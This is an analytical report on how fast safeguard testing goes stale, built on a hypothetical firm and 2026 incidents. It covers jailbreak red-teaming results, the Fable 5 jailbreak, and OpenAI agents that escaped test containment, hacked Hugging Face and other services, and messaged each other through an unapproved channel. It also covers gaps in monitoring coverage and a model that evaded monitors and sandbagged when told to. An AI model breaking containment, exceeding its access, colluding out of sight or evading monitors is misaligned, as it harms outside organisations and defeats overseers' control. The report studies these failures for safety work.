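How much credit a safeguard deserves depends largely on how well a test predicts attacks that nobody tried, and on how quickly the result goes out of date. Anyone who gives full credit for a passed test assumes that the test predicts well. Tarn guessed how fast its evidence had aged when it counted each attack on last year's model as one-tenth of a new attack. Since 2025, red teams have published a fair amount of evidence on how well tests predict untried attacks, but much less on how quickly results go out of date.

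### What expert attackers achieved

By December 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had attacked, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The answers it obtained with these jailbreaks were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

The effort needed to break safeguards varied widely. The institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first system's biology safeguards in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the second system's safeguards took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

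Each of those times comes from a single search, so neither is a precise estimate of the average. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour, one result of 7 hours is compatible with a true average from about 2 to 280 hours. Clymer and colleagues reduce this uncertainty in their example safety case by combining several testers' results.

Progress has also been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, so a developer can't use a strong result in biology as evidence that its safeguards work elsewhere. Even within one category, the UK AI Security Institute found that some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. Davies, who leads the institute's red team, also reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are 15 times easier to compromise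 than closed ones.

Safeguards also don't automatically improve as models become more capable. In data from a public attack competition, differences in general capability explained only about 10% of the differences in robustness. The institute thinks the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them. A more capable model can be easier to attack if the model monitoring it is too weak to follow the conversation.

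The red team was still succeeding in 2026. It had recently obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May.

### What a clean result leaves open

Before Anthropic released Fable 5, outside testers in a bug-bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, according to Value The Markets' *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model*. Someone claimed to have jailbroken the model that June, but Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had obtained genuinely dangerous content, as Kovacs reported for SecurityWeek.

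The 3/n rule also works for hours. With no success in 1,000 hours, Anthropic could be 95% confident that such testers would succeed no more than about once every 330 hours. But if 100 equally skilled people each spent an hour a day attacking the released model, they could still succeed as often as every three or four days, and they would match the company's 1,000 hours of testing in ten days.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and more standardised test, run for the research organisation FAR.AI. The team started with 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A computer chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The team also prepared 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save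 money, it screened the attacks on a few requests and ran only the most promising on the full set. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area.

| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
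| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Random attacks predicted fairly well where the expert's would succeed. Across the two weaker models and five areas of danger, the two sets' success rates had a correlation of 0.93. This is good evidence for giving partial credit, because it suggests a low-effort test can reveal something about attacks it didn't include, provided they use the same basic techniques.

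The test provides much weaker evidence about other kinds of attack. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the target's answers, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Those methods can be the most effective against well-defended models. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* also reports a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with no failures in the table.

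Even attacks built from the same 67 techniques could succeed. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, and by the 3/n rule, a model that resists 1,000 random combinations could still be vulnerable to 0.3% of the total, or about 300,000. Timm and colleagues present their test as a minimum standard, which a model can pass without being secure.

Grading mistakes can also make a safeguard look stronger than it is. When the researchers compared their automated graders with human judgements on 600 attempts, the graders missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. An attack that worked on every biology question could therefore score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The graders wrongly marked only about 2% of failed attempts as successful. Anyone who uses such a score to estimate risk should check a sample by hand and correct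 for the misses.

### What happened when the model changed

Timm and colleagues also ran their attacks on Grok 4.3, the version before Grok 4.5. Ten of the expert-chosen attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the number of universal jailbreaks stayed about the same or rose. A safety case that reused Grok 4.3's results for Grok 4.5 would have understated how well the safeguards worked for biology and overstated how well they worked in some other areas.

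OpenAI's models also have not improved steadily. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares how safely three successive models respond to the most severe category of biology prompts. GPT-5.5 scored 0.958, GPT-5.6 Sol fell slightly to 0.943, and Astra rose to 0.998. These scores cover only the models' own responses, without the filters and monitors around them.

These comparisons can favour the newest model. OpenAI built one fixed set of jailbreak prompts by having attacker models try to defeat earlier GPT models, so it expected those earlier models to do badly on the set. A model trained to resist such attacks may have different weaknesses that old prompts won't expose. To reduce this bias, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in Astra's training. It also tested Astra against attackers that adapt over several turns, and counted a defence as successful only if it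 withstood every attempt the attacker was allowed. Astra also did better than earlier models in these adaptive tests.

Re-running old attacks still helps show whether an old weakness has returned. OpenAI re-runs jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and adds new red-teaming with its latest attackers. But old tests gradually become less useful. OpenAI has stopped using two of its tests for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document are meant to redirect a model, because recent models pass them almost every time.

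None of these studies repeatedly tested one unchanged safeguard against attacks over months or years. Without such a study, nobody can say whether a typical biology filter stays effective for three weeks or three years. Tarn could start one with little extra work by keeping a copy of each filter and model it retires, and having every new red team spend a day attacking the old pair.

### Five reasons evidence goes out of date

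A calendar review happens on a fixed date, such as the first of every month. A trigger is an event that requires an immediate test. Whether Tarn needs a calendar review or an immediate test depends on what has changed.

| Cause | Would a calendar review catch it? | Trigger for an earlier test |
|---|---|---|
| Someone develops a new attack | Yes, if testers use recent methods | A published jailbreak, a bounty report or a suspicious account |
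| The developer updates the model | Yes, but perhaps months after release | The planned update |
| The model gains new tools or users | Yes, but perhaps months after the change | The decision to widen access |
| The developer changes the safeguard | Yes, but perhaps months after the change | Any retraining or new setting |
| A fault leaves the safeguard off | Only if testers use the affected connection | A failed automatic check |

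New attacks are the hardest to deal with because Tarn doesn't control when they appear. If someone publishes a jailbreak, Tarn can test it the same day, and OpenAI has a team on call around the clock for such reports. If the inventor keeps it secret, Tarn may have no event to respond to and has to rely on scheduled red-teaming.

Red-teaming must go beyond prompts already in circulation. Timm and colleagues rewrote public jailbreaks because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording. The jailbreaks' underlying methods often still worked. Tarn could therefore block every prompt on a public list and still be vulnerable to a reworded version of each one.

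Tarn always knows when it updates its own model, so it should test the filter with the new version before releasing it. Monitoring also needs testing again when the model changes. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read. When OpenAI told Astra to evade those monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. Astra still followed security restrictions more reliably than Sol in OpenAI's alignment tests.

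*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that suppliers can update a model without notice, so a company that builds on someone else's model can't assume it is still using the version it tested. The company could ask for notice in its contract, or run a short automatic test every day to look for changes in behaviour.

New forms of access can weaken a safeguard even if the model and filter stay the same. Fine-tuning, which lets a customer train the model further, is the clearest example. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo a model's safety training. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models had worked, but not necessarily against someone who fine-tuned the model afterwards. Tests without fine-tuning provide little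 evidence about whether either safeguard would withstand it.

Smaller product changes can matter too. Timm and colleagues note that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason more. If Tarn tested its assistant at a high reasoning setting and later offered a cheaper, faster setting, it would need to test it separately.

The developer is usually the one who changes the safeguard, often for good reasons, such as blocking fewer honest users. Tarn should re-run its earlier attacks after every change, as Anthropic did in checking Fable 5's rewritten classifier. It should also try new attacks aimed at whatever the filter now lets through.

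Faults differ from deliberate changes because nobody decides to make them. The Astra system card shows how much coverage can vary within one product. OpenAI doesn't apply its monitoring for unauthorised behaviour to one of the connections developers use, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. On another connection, the monitor still examines some requests but can't link them or pause the conversation. These gaps are deliberate and documented, but an accidental one could look the same to a customer.

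Tarn can check for such gaps much more often than it can red-team the filter. Every hour, it could use each connection to send a harmless question that the filter should always block. If any question got an answer, software would alert an engineer. The check would show that the filter is on, though not that it can resist a skilled attacker.

### Why the interval between tests matters

Suppose someone silently defeats Tarn's filter once a year on average, and each scheduled test finds and repairs the problem. The filter is then ineffective about 21% of the time if tests run every six months, and about 4% if they run monthly.

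Let λ be the average number of defeats a year while the filter is working, and T the time between tests in years. The chance that the filter still works at time t after a test is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the interval gives the share of time that the filter works, and subtracting it from 1 gives the share of time that it doesn't:

share of time down = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT) ≈ λT / 2

The approximation is the rate of defeats times the interval between tests, divided by two. A defeat is about equally likely at any point between two tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval. The approximation works well only if defeats are rare compared with tests.

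| Time between tests | Time down with one defeat a year | Approximation | Time down with four defeats a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 36.8% | 50.0% | 75.5% |
| 6 months | 21.3% | 25.0% | 56.8% |
| 3 months | 11.5% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 month | 4.1% | 4.2% | 15.0% |
| 1 week | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.7% |

In its case for Claude Opus 4's biology safeguards, Anthropic expected effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. With one silent defeat a year and no other way to discover it, Tarn would have to test about every two and a half months to keep its downtime to 10%, or about every five and a half months to keep it to 20%. Reviewing every six months, the interval in some company policies and the EU Code, would be slightly too infrequent even for 20%.

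Accounting for silent defeats raises Tarn's earlier estimate of 0.0002 severe incidents a year. If the filter stops nothing while it is down, the rate is 0.0044 with six-monthly tests, 0.0010 with monthly tests and 0.0004 with weekly tests. Of these schedules, only weekly testing keeps Tarn below its limit of 0.0005. With monthly tests, Tarn would exceed the limit even if the filter stopped every attack while it was working.

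The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The rate of defeats is constant.
- A defeat makes the filter completely useless.
- Nobody discovers the defeat before the next test.
- Every test finds the problem.
- The repair is immediate and complete.

Like the simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the estimate of incidents also assumes that a jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers.

Real tests miss some defeats. If a monthly test has only a 50% chance of finding each one, the filter is down about 11% of the time, roughly as much as with a perfect test every three months. Tarn could easily waste money by replacing a thorough quarterly exercise with a quick monthly one that misses most new attacks. The filter is also down about 11% of the time if monthly tests find every defeat but each repair takes a month.

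Tarn can also learn of defeats sooner from sources other than tests. Suppose outsiders report half of all defeats as soon as they happen, for instance through a bounty programme, and Tarn fixes those immediately. The other half stay hidden until the next test. With six-monthly tests, Tarn's downtime then falls from 21.3% to 11.5%, the same reduction as testing twice as often would achieve. Paying for reports may cost less than hiring a red team twice as often.

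The weakest part of the calculation is the assumed rate of one defeat a year, which nobody has measured for a real filter over a long period. If the true rate is four a year, monthly tests leave the filter down 15% of the time. Tarn can begin with a high estimate and test often, then lengthen the interval if several rounds by capable testers find nothing. The early results would be weak evidence, though, because after a year without a defeat, the upper bound from the 3/n rule would still be three a year.

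### Safety cases linked to live data

A dynamic safety case ties its claims to measurements that are updated while the system is in use. If a measurement leaves its acceptable range, the developer has to reopen the part of the argument that relies on it. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposed this for the most capable AI models and demonstrated it on an argument about a model's cyber abilities. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, the proposed system would partly automate revisions, using arguments that software can check and measurements called safety performance indicators.

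Tarn could attach indicators to the claims in its own case:

- The claim that the filter stays in place depends on the hourly questions. If any connection answers one, the claim reopens.
- The claim that the test used the right model and filter depends on their version numbers. If either changes, the claim reopens.
- The claim that the red team matches real attackers depends on the age of its last exercise. After three months, the claim reopens.
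- The claim that the filter slows novices enough depends on how long testers need. If they take less than a day for every five requests, the claim reopens.
- The claim that Tarn can fix a dangerous deployment within a month depends on its recent repair times. If one takes longer, the claim reopens.

The third is the three-month expiry date suggested earlier, and the others are triggered by events. Tarn would also have to decide what to do while a claim is open, such as whether to block new sign-ups or switch everyone to the older assistant.

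The January 2026 paper gives a general pattern for arguing that a system is still safe after an update. The developer shows that it followed a controlled update process, that the new version isn't significantly worse than the old one on safety tests, and that live indicators remain within limits set in advance. The developer also keeps a record of who approved the revised case.

A small test could make a much worse version of a filter look acceptable. Suppose the old version of Tarn's filter stopped 30 of 30 attacks and the new one stopped 27 of 30. The new version may fail 10% of the time, but the difference isn't statistically significant, because chance alone would produce one at least that large about 24% of the time. Tarn should state the largest decline it would accept, then run enough attacks to show that the real decline is smaller. The paper recommends this kind of test for comparing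 an AI system with human reviewers, and it would suit updates just as well.

Keeping such a case current for a leading AI model would be difficult. Developers would face the large volume of data and shortage of tools mentioned earlier, and the paper says they would also need common standards for those tools and agreement on which sources of live data to trust. Language models can speed up the drafting of safety cases, but without human review they have trouble being accurate and providing traceable evidence. The paper doesn't test its update pattern in practice. Its only case study uses 200 artificial bids to compare human reviewers with a government AI system that helps assess bids for contracts.

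False alarms would add to the work. If Tarn had 50 independent indicators and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, at least one would go off on about 40% of days. Staff might start to ignore the alarms. Tarn could widen the acceptable ranges, but it would then notice real problems later. It might do better to let only a few indicators stop the service and use the rest to help staff investigate.

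Some indicators are also ambiguous. If the filter blocks half as many requests this month as last month, fewer people may be attempting misuse, or more of them may be getting through. Tarn can tell which is happening by sending its own test questions, but only for attacks it already knows about. Someone who uses a secret jailbreak may leave every indicator unchanged, so Tarn would still need skilled people to attack the filter on a schedule.

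## What developers did when safeguards failed in 2026

Tarn's failures are invented, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each had a real safeguard fail and had to decide what would justify relying on it again. Anthropic's safeguard was a filter meant to stop customers from using a new model for hacking. OpenAI's was a set of closed environments and monitors meant to keep unreleased models off the internet.

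### Fable 5 goes off sale

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. On 12 June the US government placed both under export controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

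The order came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred foreign nationals from using either model, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic (Mowshowitz, 2026, *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*). Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

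The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The filter they defeated was recent and had just withstood the 1,000-hour search for a universal jailbreak. In the month before launch, Anthropic had also doubled the number of staff working on cyber safeguards.

Whether Amazon's discovery made the filter a lapsed safeguard depends on what Anthropic had claimed the filter would do. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. If the safety case claimed that the filter blocked every request to find software flaws, Amazon disproved it. But a jailbreak that only unlocked requests within that margin would not disprove a narrower claim that the filter blocked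 help criminals couldn't get from weaker models.

### Whether the jailbreak added any risk

Anthropic argued from the start that the jailbreak was minor. *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (ypyl, 2026) summarises the company's statement that the technique was narrow and revealed only small flaws that people already knew about. Anthropic later gave other models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit.

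Anthropic's comparison on Amazon's examples is good evidence that the answers Amazon obtained gave attackers nothing new. It tells us less about the technique, because weaker models can find the same flaws, and the same prompts might also have drawn out something only Fable 5 could do. Anthropic's argument would be much stronger if testers had tried the technique on problems that Mythos 5 solves and Opus 4.8 does not, and the jailbroken Fable 5 had failed those too. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5, but the comparison is the only test it describes.

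Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which Anthropic thinks is probably impossible. By that standard, Amazon's jailbreak would count as a failure even though it yielded little. The more modest concern that other bypasses might exist is harder to dismiss, because the model had been on sale for three days and one bypass had already succeeded.

### The return and the 99% figure

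The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day, 19 days after the order. Working with the government, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. When the technique does get through, Anthropic says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

The figure describes the repair of one known weakness. Suppose a filter fails against a share f of all attacks, and one technique is responsible for a share w of those failures. If the developer then blocks 99% of that technique's uses, the new failure rate is:

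f × (1 − 0.99w)

If the filter's failure rate, f, is 1% and the technique's share of those failures, w, is 90%, blocking the technique cuts the rate to about 0.11%, a large improvement. If w is only 5%, the rate falls to 0.95%, and the filter is hardly better than before. Anthropic gives no estimate of w. Both results are optimistic, because they hold only if people who used the blocked technique give up instead of trying another.

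Anthropic also does not give the number of attempts behind the figure. By the 3/n rule, supporting the figure would take about 300 attempts, all of them blocked, and they would have to include reworded versions of the technique.

The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how much more. Even a small increase could matter, because harmless requests vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose a million coding requests arrive in a day and ten of them use Amazon's technique. If the classifier wrongly flags one extra harmless request in every thousand, it interrupts about 1,000 more harmless requests to stop ten attacks.

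Anthropic reduces this drawback by telling the user about the block and passing the request to Opus 4.8, an older model. This limits an attacker to what Opus 4.8 can do, which is a strange remedy for this jailbreak because Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws. Blocking the jailbreak removed almost no risk if Anthropic was right that it gave no more help than the older model would, but the limit is valuable if Anthropic was wrong.

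Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says they agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. This was a real outside check, but it doesn't explain why the government wouldn't accept the old version on 12 June and accepted the new one on 30 June. Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models* describes weeks of negotiation with the White House and the Commerce Department. Anthropic doesn't mention a pass mark that the new classifier had to reach, so other developers can't tell from this episode what they would have to prove.

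Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, came back sooner. The government approved its return to a set of US organisations on 26 June. It relied on who those customers were instead of on a filter, much as Tarn might limit an assistant to laboratories whose identity it has checked.

### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

With no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is, Anthropic and the government could argue about whether Amazon's was serious without meaning the same thing. In June Anthropic proposed a common scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

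- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond what existing tools offer, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth** is the number of different offensive tasks for which it works.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little skill and effort someone needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily someone could obtain the technique.

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low for capability gain and breadth. A universal jailbreak that anyone could copy from a website would score high on all four criteria if it unlocked abilities that no other tool offered.

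Two of these scores can change even if the jailbreak doesn't. Discoverability rises when someone posts the technique. Capability gain falls as rival models improve, so a developer could rate a jailbreak as less severe even though it is just as useful to criminals as before. Each score therefore needs a date and a stated condition for revisiting it.

The draft also says little about how a developer should respond to a score. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. But its example of that class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. A developer would need to act well before then. It would also have to check each new jailbreak against its safety case, since even a low-scoring one can disprove a claim the case depends on.

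Anthropic also opened a programme for outside researchers to report cyber jailbreaks, and began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels at all hours. It promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. These measures do more than the new classifier to catch the next bypass, because they don't require anyone to know in advance what it will be.

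### How OpenAI's models got out in July

In July, OpenAI's models were taking a hacking test in a closed environment when they got around its restrictions and reached the internet, with no malicious user involved. Looking for answers to the test, they broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that they had also hacked four other, unnamed services.

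METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel (METR, 2026). About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the safeguards were in different states before the incident. The closed environment had passed tests, but the models escaped by combining previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI had protections for its public products but did not switch them on for this test. Monitors that read a model's reasoning were running on many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not on this test.

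OpenAI had a reason to leave some protections off, since a model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks. That reason doesn't apply to monitors, which can watch for a model leaving the test without stopping it from attempting the tasks. The monitors worked elsewhere in the company but did not protect this test, where OpenAI needed them. Tarn's filter failed in a similar way when an engineer left it off for one group of customers.

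OpenAI later estimated the effects of the missing safeguards. The instructions and software that surround its public product could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. The monitoring system in use by August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

These estimates support using both safeguards, but probably overstate how well they work. OpenAI judged the August monitors by an incident it had already studied, which is easier to recognise than a new one. GPT-5.6's guardrails could also have failed, since testers had already jailbroken them, as the news site Transformer pointed out.

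### Seven weeks of warnings

In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the unapproved channel and reaching the internet. The next warning came on 4 July, when the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. The leaders who dealt with it didn't know how significant the May discovery was. Staff closed one known route, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and restarted the hacking tests. By 8 July, the agents had reached the internet again by another route.

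OpenAI re-validated its containment poorly, if at all. Its account of the restart lists the repairs but doesn't mention any attempt to break out of the rebuilt system beforehand. A security alert on 19 July led staff to the agents' activity, and the next day they connected it to Hugging Face, which had disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI had relied on its containment for more than seven weeks after an agent first got past it, and for 11 days after the attempted repair.

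In its August summary, OpenAI accepted that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. Its full technical report had said only that they "could" have. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticised the weaker word and argued that reasonable monitoring, including the kind OpenAI routinely uses on its public products, would have caught the agents.

### The first pause

After the discovery, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then examined each workload to decide whether it could resume. Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks. The largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

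Restarting work piece by piece let OpenAI require more evidence for more dangerous activities. A small test of a model's behaviour could resume in a secure environment while a large training run stayed paused. This approach also required OpenAI to get many separate judgements right instead of one.

OpenAI required stronger isolation and wider monitoring in place of the old arrangements. Simple detectors now examine a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

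OpenAI wrote these requirements and decided which workloads met them. The security company CrowdStrike advised on the investigation of the incident, and two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They were there to study what the agents had done, mostly between 7 and 13 July, not to approve a restart.

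### The second halt

The new controls failed on 20 September. An agent in a training run was trying to find information in a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing its improvements in August.

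The lapse is unusually useful for studying safety cases because OpenAI named the claims that had failed. According to the incident report quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI's safety case had assumed "that the model could not access the live internet" and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

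The claim about internet access was false, and the one about monitoring was partly true. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the monitor raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, which left staff unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the review began.

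The agent had access for up to about 168 minutes. It would have had 45 if staff had paused the run 30 minutes after the alert, as OpenAI's procedure required unless they could rule out a real breach. The detector worked well, but the slow response let access last up to nearly four times as long. A safety case that claims only that monitoring will "detect" a breach doesn't show that staff will pause the run in time to limit it.

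OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by similar means. The monitor had underrated the severity of some of them. In some cases, reviewers or software had classed an agent as contained because it didn't get the information it was looking for, even though its requests had got out. Kahn also reported that Transluce had evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, so the full extent of the lapse was uncertain.

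OpenAI stopped the affected run, then all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It decided not to resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and red-teamed the whole system further. It also abandoned the model involved, even though the training process had correctly penalised what the model did.

### What it took to restart

This restart differed from July's in its red-teaming condition. OpenAI had teams of agents, running on its strongest hacking models, try to escape from the research environments, and they succeeded in several ways. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of agents escaping their environments, moving between systems and reaching the live internet.

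After July, OpenAI kept a few connections for tasks such as logging and checking identities. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the red team found flaws in almost all the services involved. Repairing only the gap from 20 September would probably have left most of those flaws in place.

OpenAI patched the flaws the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October. It says the pause lasted 11 days, though its September report suggests that the wider halt began some time after staff stopped the first run. Its most advanced models now train without live internet access. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces an OpenAI statement that intensive red-teaming is now part of the safety cases the company uses to decide whether training can proceed.

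One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. A fix that hasn't reached the systems that need it deserves no more credit than Tarn's switched-off filter.

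OpenAI concluded that its red team had found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. This is a weaker claim than the one that failed in September. It would still be true if there were difficult routes, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. The result also depends on the skill of the attacking models, so OpenAI will have to repeat the exercise when it trains a stronger one. OpenAI has said that earlier models would stop when they hit a restriction, but one of its newer models often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside its closed environment. Tests with models that gave up easily would have made that environment look more secure than it was.

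### Weaknesses in the monitors

The claim that agents couldn't hide is only as reliable as the monitors, and outsiders had examined an earlier version of them. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes testing by one METR employee and one Redwood employee from 21 July to 11 August. The two had access to OpenAI's code and the monitors' instructions, and interviewed about a dozen staff.

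METR found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system. An agent could have used one of them to keep hundreds of its recent actions from being monitored, and two settings could turn monitoring off for new agents. METR also estimated that only 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

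That range limits how much the monitors could have reduced risk. If risk were spread evenly across the traffic, a monitor that caught everything in the traffic it covered would still leave between 6% and 25% of the risk, a reduction by a factor of 4 to 17. The true reduction was probably smaller, because no monitor catches everything and the July agents did their damage in tests that the monitors didn't cover.

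The testers examined the system as it stood on 21 July, before the August improvements, so their results, published in October, can't show how many weaknesses remained by then. The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI told the testers it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. Until someone outside OpenAI repeats the attacks, readers have only the company's word that the fixes work. The testers gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive details from the summary, and the testers were not free to disclose any removals.

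### How the episodes bear on the competing views

| | Fable 5's filter, June | OpenAI's safeguards, July | OpenAI's safeguards, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| State beforehand | Recently tested | Closed environment tested, monitors not applied | Strengthened and tested in the summer |
| Who noticed | Amazon researchers | An internal team in May, a security alert in July | OpenAI's monitor |
| How long reliance continued | At most three days on sale | More than seven weeks after the first escape | Nearly three hours in the affected run |
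| Substitute | Older Claude models | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring | A full halt, then training without live internet |
| Evidence required to resume | A new classifier, but no published pass mark | Each workload had to meet new security rules | A confirmed repair and further red-teaming |
| Outside check of the repair | A US government centre tested it | None reported | None reported; OpenAI's own agents attacked it |

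A rule that credits only tested safeguards would not have prevented these failures by itself, because Anthropic had tested its filter and OpenAI had tested its closed environments. The rule would have helped more with decisions to restart. In early July OpenAI fixed the known fault and carried on, and the agents got out again almost immediately. In September it had its own models search for unknown faults, and they found many. A strict reviewer would require that kind of test before crediting the safeguards again.

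The September incident also supports giving safeguards partial credit. The monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, which deserved some credit, but the response was slow and some severity ratings were wrong, so full credit would have overstated the protection. Nobody had published a figure for how often the whole chain, from alert to shutdown, would work. OpenAI could have estimated one by staging mock escapes and timing its staff's response.

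The piecemeal restart in August was a form of conditional approval, in which OpenAI set the conditions and judged whether it had met them. One condition was that staff could stop a run quickly, but they didn't discover that the automatic stop didn't work until they needed it.

The severity of the responses did not match the damage. After a jailbreak that produced little of use to attackers, every customer lost access to two models within days because a government ordered it. When agents broke into another company, OpenAI chose to pause part of its training for two weeks. The difference may reflect who had the power to act more than any view about the evidence.

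These episodes can't show how often safeguards fail or which view would lead to the fewest disasters. They became public because something went wrong, and there is no similar record of untested safeguards that held or old tests that remained accurate. They also involved hacking, where a company can often patch the flaw and warn the victims. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about its agents' unauthorised activity. If a biology filter failed, however, the developer might have nobody to warn until someone had used the model's answers.
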